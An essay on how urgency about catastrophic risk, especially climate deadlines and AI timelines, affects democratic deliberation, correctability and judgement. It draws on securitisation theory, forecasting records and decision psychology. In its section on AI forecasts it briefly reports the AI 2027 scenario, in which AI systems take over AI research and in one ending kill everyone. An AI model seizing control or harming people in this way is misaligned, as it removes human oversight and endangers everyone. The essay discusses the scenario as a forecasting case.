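# Whether urgency about catastrophic risk distorts democratic deliberation and correctability

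## Why democracy needs time and catastrophe may not allow it

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin a large part of humanity. People have warned of such events since the first nuclear weapons, and scientists, activists and officials now also warn of climate change, pandemics, terrorism and artificial intelligence. They often demand fast action. Political theorists, lawyers and psychologists disagree about how that demand affects democratic government. It may push slow institutions to act, but it may also cut debate short, concentrate power among a few people and make mistakes harder to undo.

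The conflict is partly about time, because democracies discover their mistakes slowly. A journalist reports that a policy is failing, the opposition raises the issue, a court strikes down part of the law, and voters may remove the government at the next election. Even when everything works, this takes months, and more often years. It also depends on the country surviving long enough to hold the election. A full nuclear exchange could be over within hours and might leave nobody to investigate what went wrong.

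### Grave, likely and soon

Arguments about how much time there is tend to conflate how large a harm would be, how likely it is, and how soon it would come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used scheme covers the first two but not imminence, meaning how soon people expect the harm. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) measures a risk by its probability, its scope (how many people it affects) and its intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Scope and intensity together determine how large the harm would be. Bostrom placed existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, at the far end of both.

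A danger can be grave without being urgent. An asteroid large enough to end the human species would be about as grave as a danger can be, but such impacts are extremely rare, and as long as astronomers see none on its way, a government loses very little by debating its asteroid defences for another year. If astronomers found one due in thirty years, its urgency would depend on how long it takes to build something that can deflect it. If that took twenty-nine years, the time for debate would be nearly gone, and the danger would be urgent even though the impact was decades away. A near harm need not be urgent if nothing anyone does will change it.

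Albert (2022), in *Climate emergency and securitization politics*, reports a test for emergencies proposed by the writer Paul Gilding. The risk must be high, the consequences of failure must be unmanageable or unacceptable, and a response must come within a limited time to work. Albert objects that the test doesn't specify how high the risk must be or who must find the consequences unacceptable. This is a problem because the public would ordinarily debate those questions, and the test is meant to determine whether there is time for that debate.

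In *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, Wilson and Orlove (2019) try to distinguish the terms for time pressure used in the climate debate, without judging whether they apply to the climate. They use "catastrophe" to refer only to size. A crisis is a turning point at which events have made a situation unstable and a dramatic change follows. The Greek verb behind "crisis" meant to separate, choose or judge, but the *Oxford English Dictionary* now marks the senses to do with judgement and deliberation as obsolete, and a crisis in the modern sense can happen without anyone making a decision.

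An emergency leaves more room for people to act. Wilson and Orlove draw on the geographer Ben Anderson, who finds two kinds of time in an emergency. One is a present so compressed that any pause looks dangerous and parliamentary procedure looks like an obstacle. The other is an interval during which action can still prevent the harm. This second kind is hopeful, since nobody would hurry if the outcome were already fixed.

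Crises and emergencies both involve urgency, which Wilson and Orlove describe mainly as a person's sense that they must act now. Opportunities can be urgent as well as threats. Urgency can also be a claim that people must act soon because delay itself would make things worse. The claim can be true without the feeling, and vice versa. An official may feel no hurry about a danger that it will soon be too late to prevent, yet feel great hurry about one that could safely wait. Speakers who use emergency framing, which means describing a danger as a crisis or emergency that calls for immediate action, are usually trying both to make people feel urgency and to establish that the claim is true.

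### Deliberation, and the chance to be wrong

Deliberation is the public exchange of reasons among equals before a collective decision. Theorists identify it by whether participants have equal influence, whether they can speak freely, and whether the proceedings are open. *Deliberative democracy*, a Tufts University web page, explains that defining it by whether it reaches the right answer would be circular. A citizens' assembly can therefore deliberate and still make the wrong decision, while a general who decides alone has not deliberated even if the decision is right.

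Deliberative democrats accept that some decisions will be made without debate. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson give priority to justifying decisions with reasons that free and equal people looking for fair terms should accept. But they allow bargaining, and even secret operations ordered by an executive, provided that somebody justifies the use of such methods at some point in a deliberative process. A government could therefore act tonight and give its reasons next month and still meet the standard, as long as that later justification actually takes place.

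Correctability is how easily people can notice that a decision was wrong, contest it and reverse it, which is distinct from how much they deliberated beforehand. People need information and a free press to notice a mistake, courts and an opposition to contest it, and someone with the power to change course to reverse it. Reversal also requires that the effects can still be undone. A curfew that a mayor orders overnight, and that lapses after a week, involves hardly any deliberation but is easy to correct. A parliament may debate a dam for ten years and still make a decision that can't be corrected, because the dam permanently floods a valley.

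The best-known case for keeping decisions correctable comes from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, who turned to politics as fascism spread across Europe. Popper thought political theorists had spent too much effort asking who should rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he thought it better to ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. On this view, democracy has the modest merit that majorities, though often mistaken, can get rid of a government without bloodshed.

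Popper wanted reform to work in much the same way. In a 1940 lecture, which the blogger leontrolski (2022) reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, he contrasted the "Utopian" engineer, who rebuilds society from a blueprint, with the "piecemeal" engineer, who alters one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the arbitration courts. If a small reform fails, the damage is limited and not very hard to repair. Its effects are also easier to identify because little else has changed. The Utopian engineer has neither advantage. Rebuilding a whole society inconveniences many people for years, so the planner has to ignore complaints, and suppressing the unreasonable ones also suppresses the reasonable ones. The planner then has no good way to learn whether the plan works. People also cling to the blueprint because they have sacrificed so much for it.

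Popper's objection applies to the scale of some of the measures people propose for preventing a catastrophe, not to acting quickly. He wanted the piecemeal reformer to look for "the greatest and most urgent evils" and fight those first, and preventing a catastrophe fits that aim well.

The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander thinks Popper drew too sharp a choice between piecemeal reform and remaking society. Some problems are so entangled that solving one makes another worse. In *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024) compares the piecemeal reformer to a climber who only ever steps upward and so gets stuck on a low hill, with a higher peak across the valley. Alexander would have reformers look at the entangled problems together, which is still far less than remaking society.

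That objection concerns how good the results will be. For catastrophes, a more serious objection is that trial and error works only if we survive the errors. Bostrom writes that with existential risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so societies need foresight and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its burdens, including moral ones.

This is right about the final event, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Most pandemics and terrorist attacks leave survivors who can learn from them. Some learning is possible even about the worst dangers. In Bostrom's own example, smaller meteor strikes help people estimate the odds of a larger one. Forecasts can also be wrong. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know to be impossible. Bostrom still counts this as a risk that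 people ran at the time, because they could only act on what they knew. That seems fair, but it means that the case for preventive action rests on estimates, which argument can correct where experience cannot. A society that cuts the argument short loses a check that is hard to replace. Preventive measures may also do harm (response risk), and a sweeping one is the sort of large, untried experiment that worried Popper.

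### Declaring a matter of survival

Officials can treat a danger as more or less urgent than it is. In the 1990s the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, developed a theory of how an issue comes to be treated as urgent. They used the term "securitisation" for moving an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a threat to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its classic form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out its parts.

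A speaker, usually someone influential such as a minister or a military leader, starts the process by declaring that something with a legitimate claim to survive is in mortal danger. This may be the state, a nation, an industry or the planet's climate. The speaker then asks for measures that the normal rules would not permit, such as emergency powers. At that stage there is only a "securitising move". It succeeds if the relevant audience, which may be the whole public or a small circle of politicians and officers, accepts both the threat and the need for the measures. The theorists regard the declaration as a speech act, meaning that saying the words changes the situation, as it does when someone names a ship.

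Appeals to survival are especially powerful because they put survival ahead of every other issue. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that a state that fails to deal with a threat to its survival will cease to exist as a sovereign unit, and every other question then becomes irrelevant. Anyone who accepts this premise has little ground for asking the state to attend to schools or civil liberties as well. Wæver also saw that this is convenient for people in office, who can always try to securitise an issue to gain control of it, and can then change the rules while their opponents are challenging them.

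None of this shows whether the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking contrasts road accidents with terrorism, which kills far fewer people each year but has served to justify mass surveillance and long wars since September 2001. The contrast shows that the response is not proportional to the number of deaths. It is weaker evidence that the fear was baseless, because attackers, unlike traffic, can plan something bigger, so past deaths are a poor measure of the whole risk.

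Whether a securitisation succeeds depends partly on its audience. Albert reports that by August 2022, 2,252 jurisdictions, including 18 national governments, had declared a climate emergency, and no state had suspended routine democratic procedure to cut emissions. On the original theory, that is a failed securitisation. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, describes a similar uncertainty over American efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, since European firms and publics may not accept the description. Scholars have divided into what Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, calls philosophical and sociological interpretations of the theory. Thierry Balzacq's sociological version, which Albert draws on, gives more weight to the setting and to the power of both speaker and listeners.

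Albert also doubts that an emergency has to shrink democracy. Citizens' movements, not ministers, did much to bring about the climate emergency declarations. An emergency driven by citizens could open a period of "extraordinary politics" in which organised citizens rewrite the basic rules. Albert admits that speed, justice and inclusion would conflict, and that revolutionary periods have ended in repression before. Most of the declarations have so far led at best to incremental plans, so this kind of democratic renewal remains mostly a possibility. Still, it is a fair reply to anyone who treats the word "emergency" as inherently authoritarian.

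### Losing when there is no next time

The Copenhagen School looked at one issue at a time. In *In the Long Run*, Jonathan White (2024), a political theorist at the London School of Economics, asks what happens when a large part of society believes that time is running out on several issues at once. He begins with the old puzzle of why people obey leaders they voted against. The usual answer is that defeat is provisional, because the losers may win the next election. Supporters of democracy have excused unjust majorities and badly drafted constitutions in a similar way, by arguing that later generations can put them right.

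A voter might believe, because of a climate deadline, that the decisive choices will be made within three years, in a country whose parliament sits for five. If this voter's side loses an election, the next one will come too late to matter. The defeat is final for this voter, and the usual reason for accepting it is gone. White adds that opposing groups can be in this position at the same time, some fearing environmental collapse and others fearing what the state will do to their way of life to prevent it.

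In a later article, *The Future as a Democratic Resource*, White calls what such voters have lost "anticipatory legitimacy", the acceptance that institutions earn because people expect another chance. Broad causes help to sustain it. A party that stands for social equality can lose several elections and still pursue its goal, but if a party stands for meeting a numerical target by a set date, that date may pass before it wins.

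The reasoning is persuasive, but the causal claim is hard to check. White reads the storming of the United States Capitol in 2021 and of Brazil's presidential palace in 2023 as signs of a politics of the showdown. But many in both crowds believed that their opponents had stolen the election, which gave them a reason to reject the result however long the future looked to them. Mills (2025), reviewing the book in *Democracy in an age of emergencies*, objects to White's suspicion of targets, because targets give people something to organise around and force decisions that would otherwise be put off. White acknowledges that the long view can also be abused. In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, White describes how defenders of capitalism ask the public not to judge the system yet, because the wealth has still to trickle down.

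Much of this is theory, but evidence can help answer three questions it leaves open. Does urgency distort decisions, or do people in a hurry choose about as well as they would with more time? Can a government act fast and still keep its decisions open to challenge and revision, so that it eventually gives the justification Gutmann and Thompson allow it to postpone? And can people who put survival above every other concern make the catastrophe more likely by trying to prevent it?

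## How a forecast becomes a deadline

White's voter gives up on the next election because of a climate deadline. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, never set a deadline, though the best-known one is based on its work. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how negotiators, scientists and campaigners arrived at that deadline over about 25 years. They converted a vague danger into a temperature, the temperature into an amount of carbon dioxide, and that amount into a date. Each conversion made the danger easier to grasp but left something out.

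### From danger to date

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments set out to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they didn't say how much interference was dangerous. Experts considered measuring it by greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat or sea level, and came to favour average global temperature. From the mid-1990s they increasingly treated 2°C of warming above the pre-industrial level as the limit, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5°C as a more ambitious aim. Once the limit was a number, it was easy to forget that somebody had made a political choice about how much danger to accept. People on a low-lying island may make that choice differently from people in a rich inland country.

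The next step came from the discovery that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Each temperature limit therefore has a carbon budget, which is the total the world can emit without exceeding that limit. Dividing what is left of the budget by yearly emissions gives the time remaining. If 400 billion tonnes were left and the world emitted 40 billion a year, the budget would last ten years. If emissions halved tomorrow, it would last twenty, and if they fell to net zero in time, it would never run out. The deadline therefore depends on future emissions.

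The IPCC's special report of October 2018 drew on a related method, which uses the observed rate of warming instead of a modelled budget. It concluded that the world would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if warming continued at its current rate. *The Guardian* reported in its headline that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. It left out the late end of the range and the condition about the rate of warming, and referred to a "catastrophe" instead of the crossing of a temperature limit.

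Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* (2019), trace the number to a different finding in the same IPCC report, that holding warming to 1.5°C would require the world to cut emissions by about half by 2030 and to net zero around mid-century. So 2030 was both the earliest likely year for reaching the limit and a milestone on the way to avoiding it. The phrase "twelve years left" conflates a forecast of what happens if nobody changes course with a requirement for staying within the limit.

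Asayama and colleagues understand why the phrase spread. Most people find it easier to imagine running out of time than to picture a gigatonne of carbon dioxide. Research institutes in Canada and Germany put countdown clocks on their websites, and later research at King's College London found that stating the time left makes an environmental threat feel closer than naming a year does.

### What the critics predicted

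By 2019, school strikes had spread around the world and the British parliament had declared a climate emergency. Asayama and colleagues plausibly attribute much of this to the 12-year headlines, although the first emergency declaration came two years before those headlines. The rest of their case was conjecture about what would happen next.

Asayama and colleagues expected governments to extend the deadline instead of meeting it. One way is overshoot, which means letting the temperature pass the limit for a while and basing the carbon budget on when it comes back down. Another is solar geoengineering, which reflects some sunlight away from the Earth. This could stop warming quickly without reducing emissions, but somebody would later have to remove the carbon dioxide from the air, or the world would have to keep reflecting sunlight indefinitely. They compare this to taking out a loan. They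 cite psychological research in which people who were short of something borrowed too much, but governments negotiating over decades may not behave like people in an experiment.

They also expected officials to judge climate policy by whether it met the numerical target, and to neglect whether it was just and sustainable. Some politicians might use the emergency to justify authoritarian government. And if the deadline passed without a visible disaster, the public might stop believing climate scientists.

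### Three years, starting in 2017

In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement as a UN official, and six co-authors published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in *Nature*. They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, and they listed what the world should have achieved by then. In June 2020 the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds went through the list in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*.

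| Target for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities upgrade 3% of buildings a year to zero or near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% renovated to any standard (2019) |
| $1 trillion a year goes to climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
| Issuers sell over $810 billion of green bonds | Perhaps $255 billion (2019) |

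The world had met none of the specific targets. Emissions fell in 2020, but only because the pandemic had slowed the economy, and they were already rebounding. Some items on the list were too vague to check, such as "commitments" to double the use of public transport. Reynolds thought deadlines like this one would make supporters despair and give opponents an argument, especially if the authors then moved the date.

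The essay looks more accurate now than it did in 2020. Its warning was conditional, and the condition was met. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, as the news site Carbon Brief reported in *UNEP* (2026). In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that the chance of holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot was gone. Figueres and her co-authors were about right on that goal, the lower of the two set in Paris. They were probably too gloomy about the higher one, keeping warming well below 2°C, which UNEP still considers achievable.

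Reynolds's older examples failed in different ways. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He attached no conditions to the forecast, so by 1980 anyone could see that it was wrong. In 2006 Al Gore, the former US vice president, said the world had ten years to take drastic measures before reaching a "point of no return". It is hard to say whether Gore was wrong, because that depends on what the world can no longer return to.

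### The 1.5°C limit after its deadline

The prediction about moving the deadline has held up well. Every year UNEP calculates an emissions gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what a temperature goal requires. In 2026 it changed the path against which it measures the gap for 1.5°C. In its summary, which the blog Desdemona Despair reposted in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP describes the new path as the "lowest possible" overshoot. Warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, with about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes measured against this path, but would have been 25 billion against the old one, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, told journalists that 1.5°C was still the goal but that the world must now approach it "from above".

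Asayama and colleagues had described almost exactly this manoeuvre, but they thought it would appeal because it hid failure. UNEP acknowledged the failure openly, blaming decades of insufficient action and publishing the old gap next to the new one. The new path is also demanding, since it requires the world to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while full delivery of the new national pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%. Still, anyone who saw the two gap figures without the explanation would think that the gap had shrunk by more than a third.

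The prediction about stopgaps has come only partly true. The news service SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on “Inevitable” Overshoot of 1.5°C* notes that a separate UNEP report on overshoot, published in September 2026, never mentions solar geoengineering. In May a UNEP working paper had rejected it as a viable climate solution. Academics, charities and private companies are increasingly exploring it, but that is still far from using it. UNEP's plan also postpones some of the work, however, because it relies on people later removing carbon dioxide from the air. According to SRM360, the September report projects that even an optimistic expansion of carbon removal would lower temperatures by no more than a few tenths of a degree this century, and returning from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would require a drop of three tenths.

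There is less evidence about public trust. *Deadlines may be effective in building support for climate change action* (Wells, 2021) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 participants by the communication researcher Patrice Kohl and a colleague. Some participants read an article that gave a deadline for climate action, some read one that mentioned a deadline and refuted it, and a control group read nothing. Both articles left readers more confident that they could do something about climate change, but only the deadline article raised support for political action above the control group's level. Kohl found no sign of despair. This counts against the claim that deadlines paralyse people, but the deadline in the article was still years away.

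The fear about credibility concerns what happens after the deadline passes. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer and one of Asayama's co-authors, told the magazine Grist in 2025 that passing 1.5°C could breed cynicism among people who had learned to see it as the end of the game. The research group Climate Analytics says in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that UNEP may now be encouraging the same mood. Both are worries about how the public will react, not measurements of its reaction.

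### Was the date useful anyway?

Wagner and Samaras accept most of the scientific criticism. They agree that the world will not end in 2030, and they quote the NASA scientist Kate Marvel, who described climate change as "a slope we slide down" and not a cliff. But they defend the date as a guide to action. The average car on the road is about 12 years old, and power plants last for decades, so decisions made now determine much of what people will emit in the 2030s. A deadline ten or twelve years away is close enough to hold politicians' attention and still leaves time to replace some of those cars and plants. Because every avoided tonne of emissions helps, missing the deadline would not be a reason to stop cutting them.

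Hulme would do without such dates. He notes that the UN's development goals also have a 2030 target, yet nobody believes it will be pointless to reduce poverty in 2031. That is a good argument against treating a date as the point after which action is useless, but it doesn't count against Wagner and Samaras, who want a target date like the one in the development goals.

They disagree with Throp and Laybourn's *Global warming* (2023) about whether harm grows gradually as the planet warms. Throp and Laybourn agree with Hulme that 1.5°C is a poor focus for policy, but for nearly the opposite reason. They expect some tipping points, at which parts of the natural world break down abruptly, and they think these become much more likely above 1.5°C. They would rather set targets for avoiding particular threats, such as simultaneous harvest failures in several major farming regions. If they are right,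 each further year of warming may push the world past a tipping point that nobody has located. A single date would then be too precise, but delay would be as dangerous as the campaigners thought.

The 12-year figure has also proved a better forecast of when warming would pass 1.5°C than its critics expected. UNEP now expects that to happen within the next few years, close to the early end of the IPCC's range and about a decade before its midpoint. The headline was still wrong to equate passing 1.5°C with catastrophe, but a government that had planned around the middle of the range would have been late.

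In *This is not an 'emergency'*, the philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author argue that the word "emergency" is too optimistic for climate change. People expect an emergency to be short and life to return to normal afterwards, whereas the climate will go on changing for generations. They also suspect that declaring an emergency lets institutions feel they have responded. They describe a city that declared a climate emergency and then a housing emergency, after which its council spent most of its time on housing.

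Declarations have had somewhat more effect than that story suggests. Darebin, a council in Australia, made the first in December 2016. MacAdams (2026) reports in *10 Years on* that more than 2,300 public bodies had followed by 2026, barely more than the 2,252 that Albert counted in 2022. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency*, an analysis of 300 local declarations, found that the most common motives were political positioning, earlier environmental work and pressure from civil society. In the Australian state of Victoria, where 39 of 79 councils had declared by the end of 2022, *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) found effects on council policy beyond symbolism, though these don't show that emissions fell.

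In Britain, more than 600 councils have declared a climate emergency. *UK*, an article by the campaign group Climate Emergency Declaration, describes the declarations as typically non-binding and reports that a handful of councils have been rescinding or reviewing theirs since early 2025. The group blames a changed political climate and tight budgets. The fear of authoritarian rule looks misplaced in this case, because the declarations gave councils little new power and councillors can vote to end them.

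### The year in the title

Forecasts of advanced AI have been compressed in a similar way. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its endings, kill everyone by mid-2030. Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would begin in 2027. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to write down what seemed most likely on the big questions, including timing, and then had to fill in details that were individually improbable.

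The most likely year for an event can be well before the year by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and divides the remaining 50% between later years, each with a small chance, and the event never happening. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030 (the median). Headlines usually report only one of these dates, although both summarise the same forecast.

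*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, lists the group's past median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The term roughly means AI that matches top human experts at almost any mental task.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
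| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither of them had 2027 as a median when *AI 2027* came out. Newspapers nevertheless reported their later dates as a retreat from that year, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new median. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's date had moved by two or three years. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, and putting a single year in the title probably added to the confusion.

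Most forecasters, by contrast, underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open mathematics questions, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who writes about AI and was more bullish than most, had put the chance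 of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, gives a different impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, four were too early, including the claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Five is a tiny sample, and prominent predictions are probably bolder than average. The two scorecards also cover partly different things. AI has improved faster than expected on tests and in mathematics, while jobs and the wider economy have changed more slowly, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP by now. We can't infer from these scores whether or when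 a catastrophe will come, but they do show that a government relying on the typical expert would have thought AI was decades away from doing some things it can already do.

### Dates that people can correct

Dated warnings can be too early or too late, so it matters how easily people can find the error and change course. A stated range helps because readers can see how wrong the central date could be. The IPCC gave a range, but most of the public never heard about its upper end of 34 years. A forecaster who wants people to hear the range probably has to put it in the headline.

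Stating a forecast's conditions matters just as much when people can influence the danger. If the date passes without the predicted harm, the forecast may have been wrong, or people may have heeded it. Readers can tell which only if the forecaster said what would happen under which policies, as Figueres and her co-authors did. The terms also have to be exact enough to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the AI company Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but calls for a more precise definition of what it expects and for intermediate predictions, which would let outsiders notice an error before the final date.

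Forecasters also need to keep their old numbers public, as UNEP did when it printed both gaps. The AI Futures Project has publicly graded its 2025 predictions and keeps issuing updates, including one subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Such a record lets readers distinguish a forecaster who is learning from one who pushes the date back whenever it gets close. However, newspapers can cover the revisions selectively. Kokotajlo's published median had already moved from about 2070 to 2027 in the years before *AI 2027*, but newspapers picked up the later, reassuring shift of two or three years instead.

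## What time pressure does to judgement

Even an accurate deadline changes how people decide, because people who think time is short stop looking for evidence sooner. That can be sensible, as when a driver sees a shape in the road and brakes before working out what it is. Urgency distorts judgement when people make errors they could have avoided in the same time, or when they gain nothing by hurrying. Showing that people make more errors in a hurry isn't enough to establish distortion, because the extra speed may be worth the lost accuracy.

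### The price of speed

Psychologists study this trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, which they mostly apply to quick choices between two options, such as whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In the model, evidence arrives in small, noisy pieces, and the person keeps a running total of how far it favours one side. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold on either side.

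The model has three quantities. The drift, v, is how strongly the evidence points to the right answer on average. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, it reflects both the difficulty of the question and the ability of the person answering it. The noise, s, is how much the evidence varies from moment to moment. The threshold, a, is how much evidence the person demands before deciding. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas equivalent to these:

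```
accuracy           = 1 / (1 + exp(-2av/s²))
mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)
```

If v and s are both 1, only the threshold matters.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Raising the evidence threshold from 0.5 to 1 adds 15 percentage points and takes about half a unit more time. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 10 points and takes more than twice as much extra time. Going on to 3 would add less than two points for another whole unit. When a question is harder because the evidence is half as strong, reaching 88% accuracy takes about 3 units instead of 0.76, so a time limit that barely affects an easy decision can make a hard one much less accurate.

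Fixed deadlines also reduce accuracy, even when the average time taken stays the same. If everybody must answer at exactly 0.76, accuracy is 81%, compared with 88% for people who take 0.76 on average but can stop early when the evidence is clear and continue when it isn't.

Bogacz and colleagues also prove that one threshold gives the most correct answers per unit of time. Someone who lowers the threshold because delay has become more harmful may therefore be deciding well.

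This assumes that the evidence points, on average, towards the truth. If a slant in the sources exactly cancels the signal, accuracy stays at 50% however long people take. If the slant is twice as strong as the signal, the drift becomes -1, and accuracy at the three thresholds falls from 27% to 12% to 2%. A committee that spent another year reading the same slanted reports would become more certain and more likely to be wrong.

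### Urgent tasks and short budgets

Some errors people make under time pressure save no useful time. Medical Xpress (2018) reports five experiments by the marketing researcher Meng Zhu and two co-authors, in which people chose tasks with a short time window over tasks that paid better. They focused on how long each task would remain available and gave less attention to its value. The effect was stronger in people who thought of themselves as busy. A busy minister may make the same mistake, although the experiments involved small tasks with known rewards.

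Asayama and colleagues expected governments to borrow against the future once a climate deadline came close. The psychology behind that idea comes largely from five 2012 experiments, which Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir later repeated on a much larger scale in *An exercise in self-replication*. The researchers made players "rich" or "poor" by giving them more or less of something they needed. In a quiz, rich players had 50 seconds a round and poor players had 15. In a slingshot game, rich players had 15 shots a level and poor players had three. Some players could borrow from later rounds, usually at high interest.

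Poor players concentrated harder and used each shot better. But they borrowed so much that they scored worse than poor players who could not borrow. The original studies had about 60 to 140 people each, and the replications had about 900 to 1,500.

| Finding | 2012 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Slingshot points per shot, poor against rich | 2.31 against 1.67 | 2.42 against 1.91 |
| Share of time budget borrowed in the quiz, poor against rich | 22% against 8% | 29% against 8% |
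| Correlation between poor players' care in aiming and their later borrowing | 0.34 | -0.007 |
| Share of variation explained by previews helping the rich more than the poor | 3.1% | 0.1% (not significant) |
| Correct answers on a later attention test, poor against rich | 45.1 against 52.9 | 44.1 against 42.0 |

Nine of the 13 original results replicated, including greater focus and over-borrowing. The attention test gave the opposite result, so there is no good evidence here that scarcity tires the mind. The evidence that focusing on one problem makes people neglect others also became much weaker. In the preview experiment, players could see the next question while answering the current one. In 2012 only the rich players seemed to benefit, which suggested that the poor players were too absorbed to look ahead, but the larger study found only a very small difference. Shah and colleagues say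 this part of the theory needs further testing.

Neglect would matter more to deliberation than borrowing, because a parliament absorbed in one danger might overlook the side effects of its response. The wider literature doesn't settle the question. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 online scarcity studies with samples two and a half times the original size. Only four gave significant results, and in six the effect was reversed. The successes mostly involved people who felt short of money making decisions about money. Feeling poor for a few minutes had little effect on how well people could think.

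Outside the laboratory, poorer people do tend to score lower on cognitive tests. Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, cite a meta-analysis of 256 results that put the difference at between 0.29 and 0.58 standard deviations. Much of that difference seems tied to education, however, so it is a poor guide to how a deadline affects well-educated officials.

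### Wanting an answer

Time pressure, like noise and fatigue, can also make people prefer almost any firm answer to continued uncertainty. In *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his co-author Donna Webster called this the need for closure. People with this need tend to "seize" on early information that allows a conclusion, and then "freeze", holding on to that conclusion and resisting later information.

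In an experiment that Kruglanski and Tallie Freund published in 1983, trainee teachers in Israel graded an essay. Some thought the writer had a European Jewish background, others a Middle Eastern or North African one. The writer's apparent origin influenced the grade more when the trainees were short of time, and less when they expected to have to justify their marks.

Freezing damages correctability more than seizing does, because a person who has frozen gives too little weight to better evidence when it arrives. Someone who only lowers the threshold will make more mistakes but can still change course. Bogacz and colleagues discuss a variant of their model that behaves similarly, with early evidence counting for more than late evidence. The running total speeds up in whichever direction it first moves, so decisions come faster, but misleading early evidence is harder to overcome.

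People also differ in how they respond to a deadline. In the research Wilson and Orlove's 2019 paper reviewed, people who habitually feel short of time tended to do better under time limits but worse when the situation was uncertain, because they relied too much on methods that had worked before. People who seldom feel hurried coped well with uncertainty but badly with deadlines. An unfamiliar catastrophe with a close deadline would put both groups at a disadvantage.

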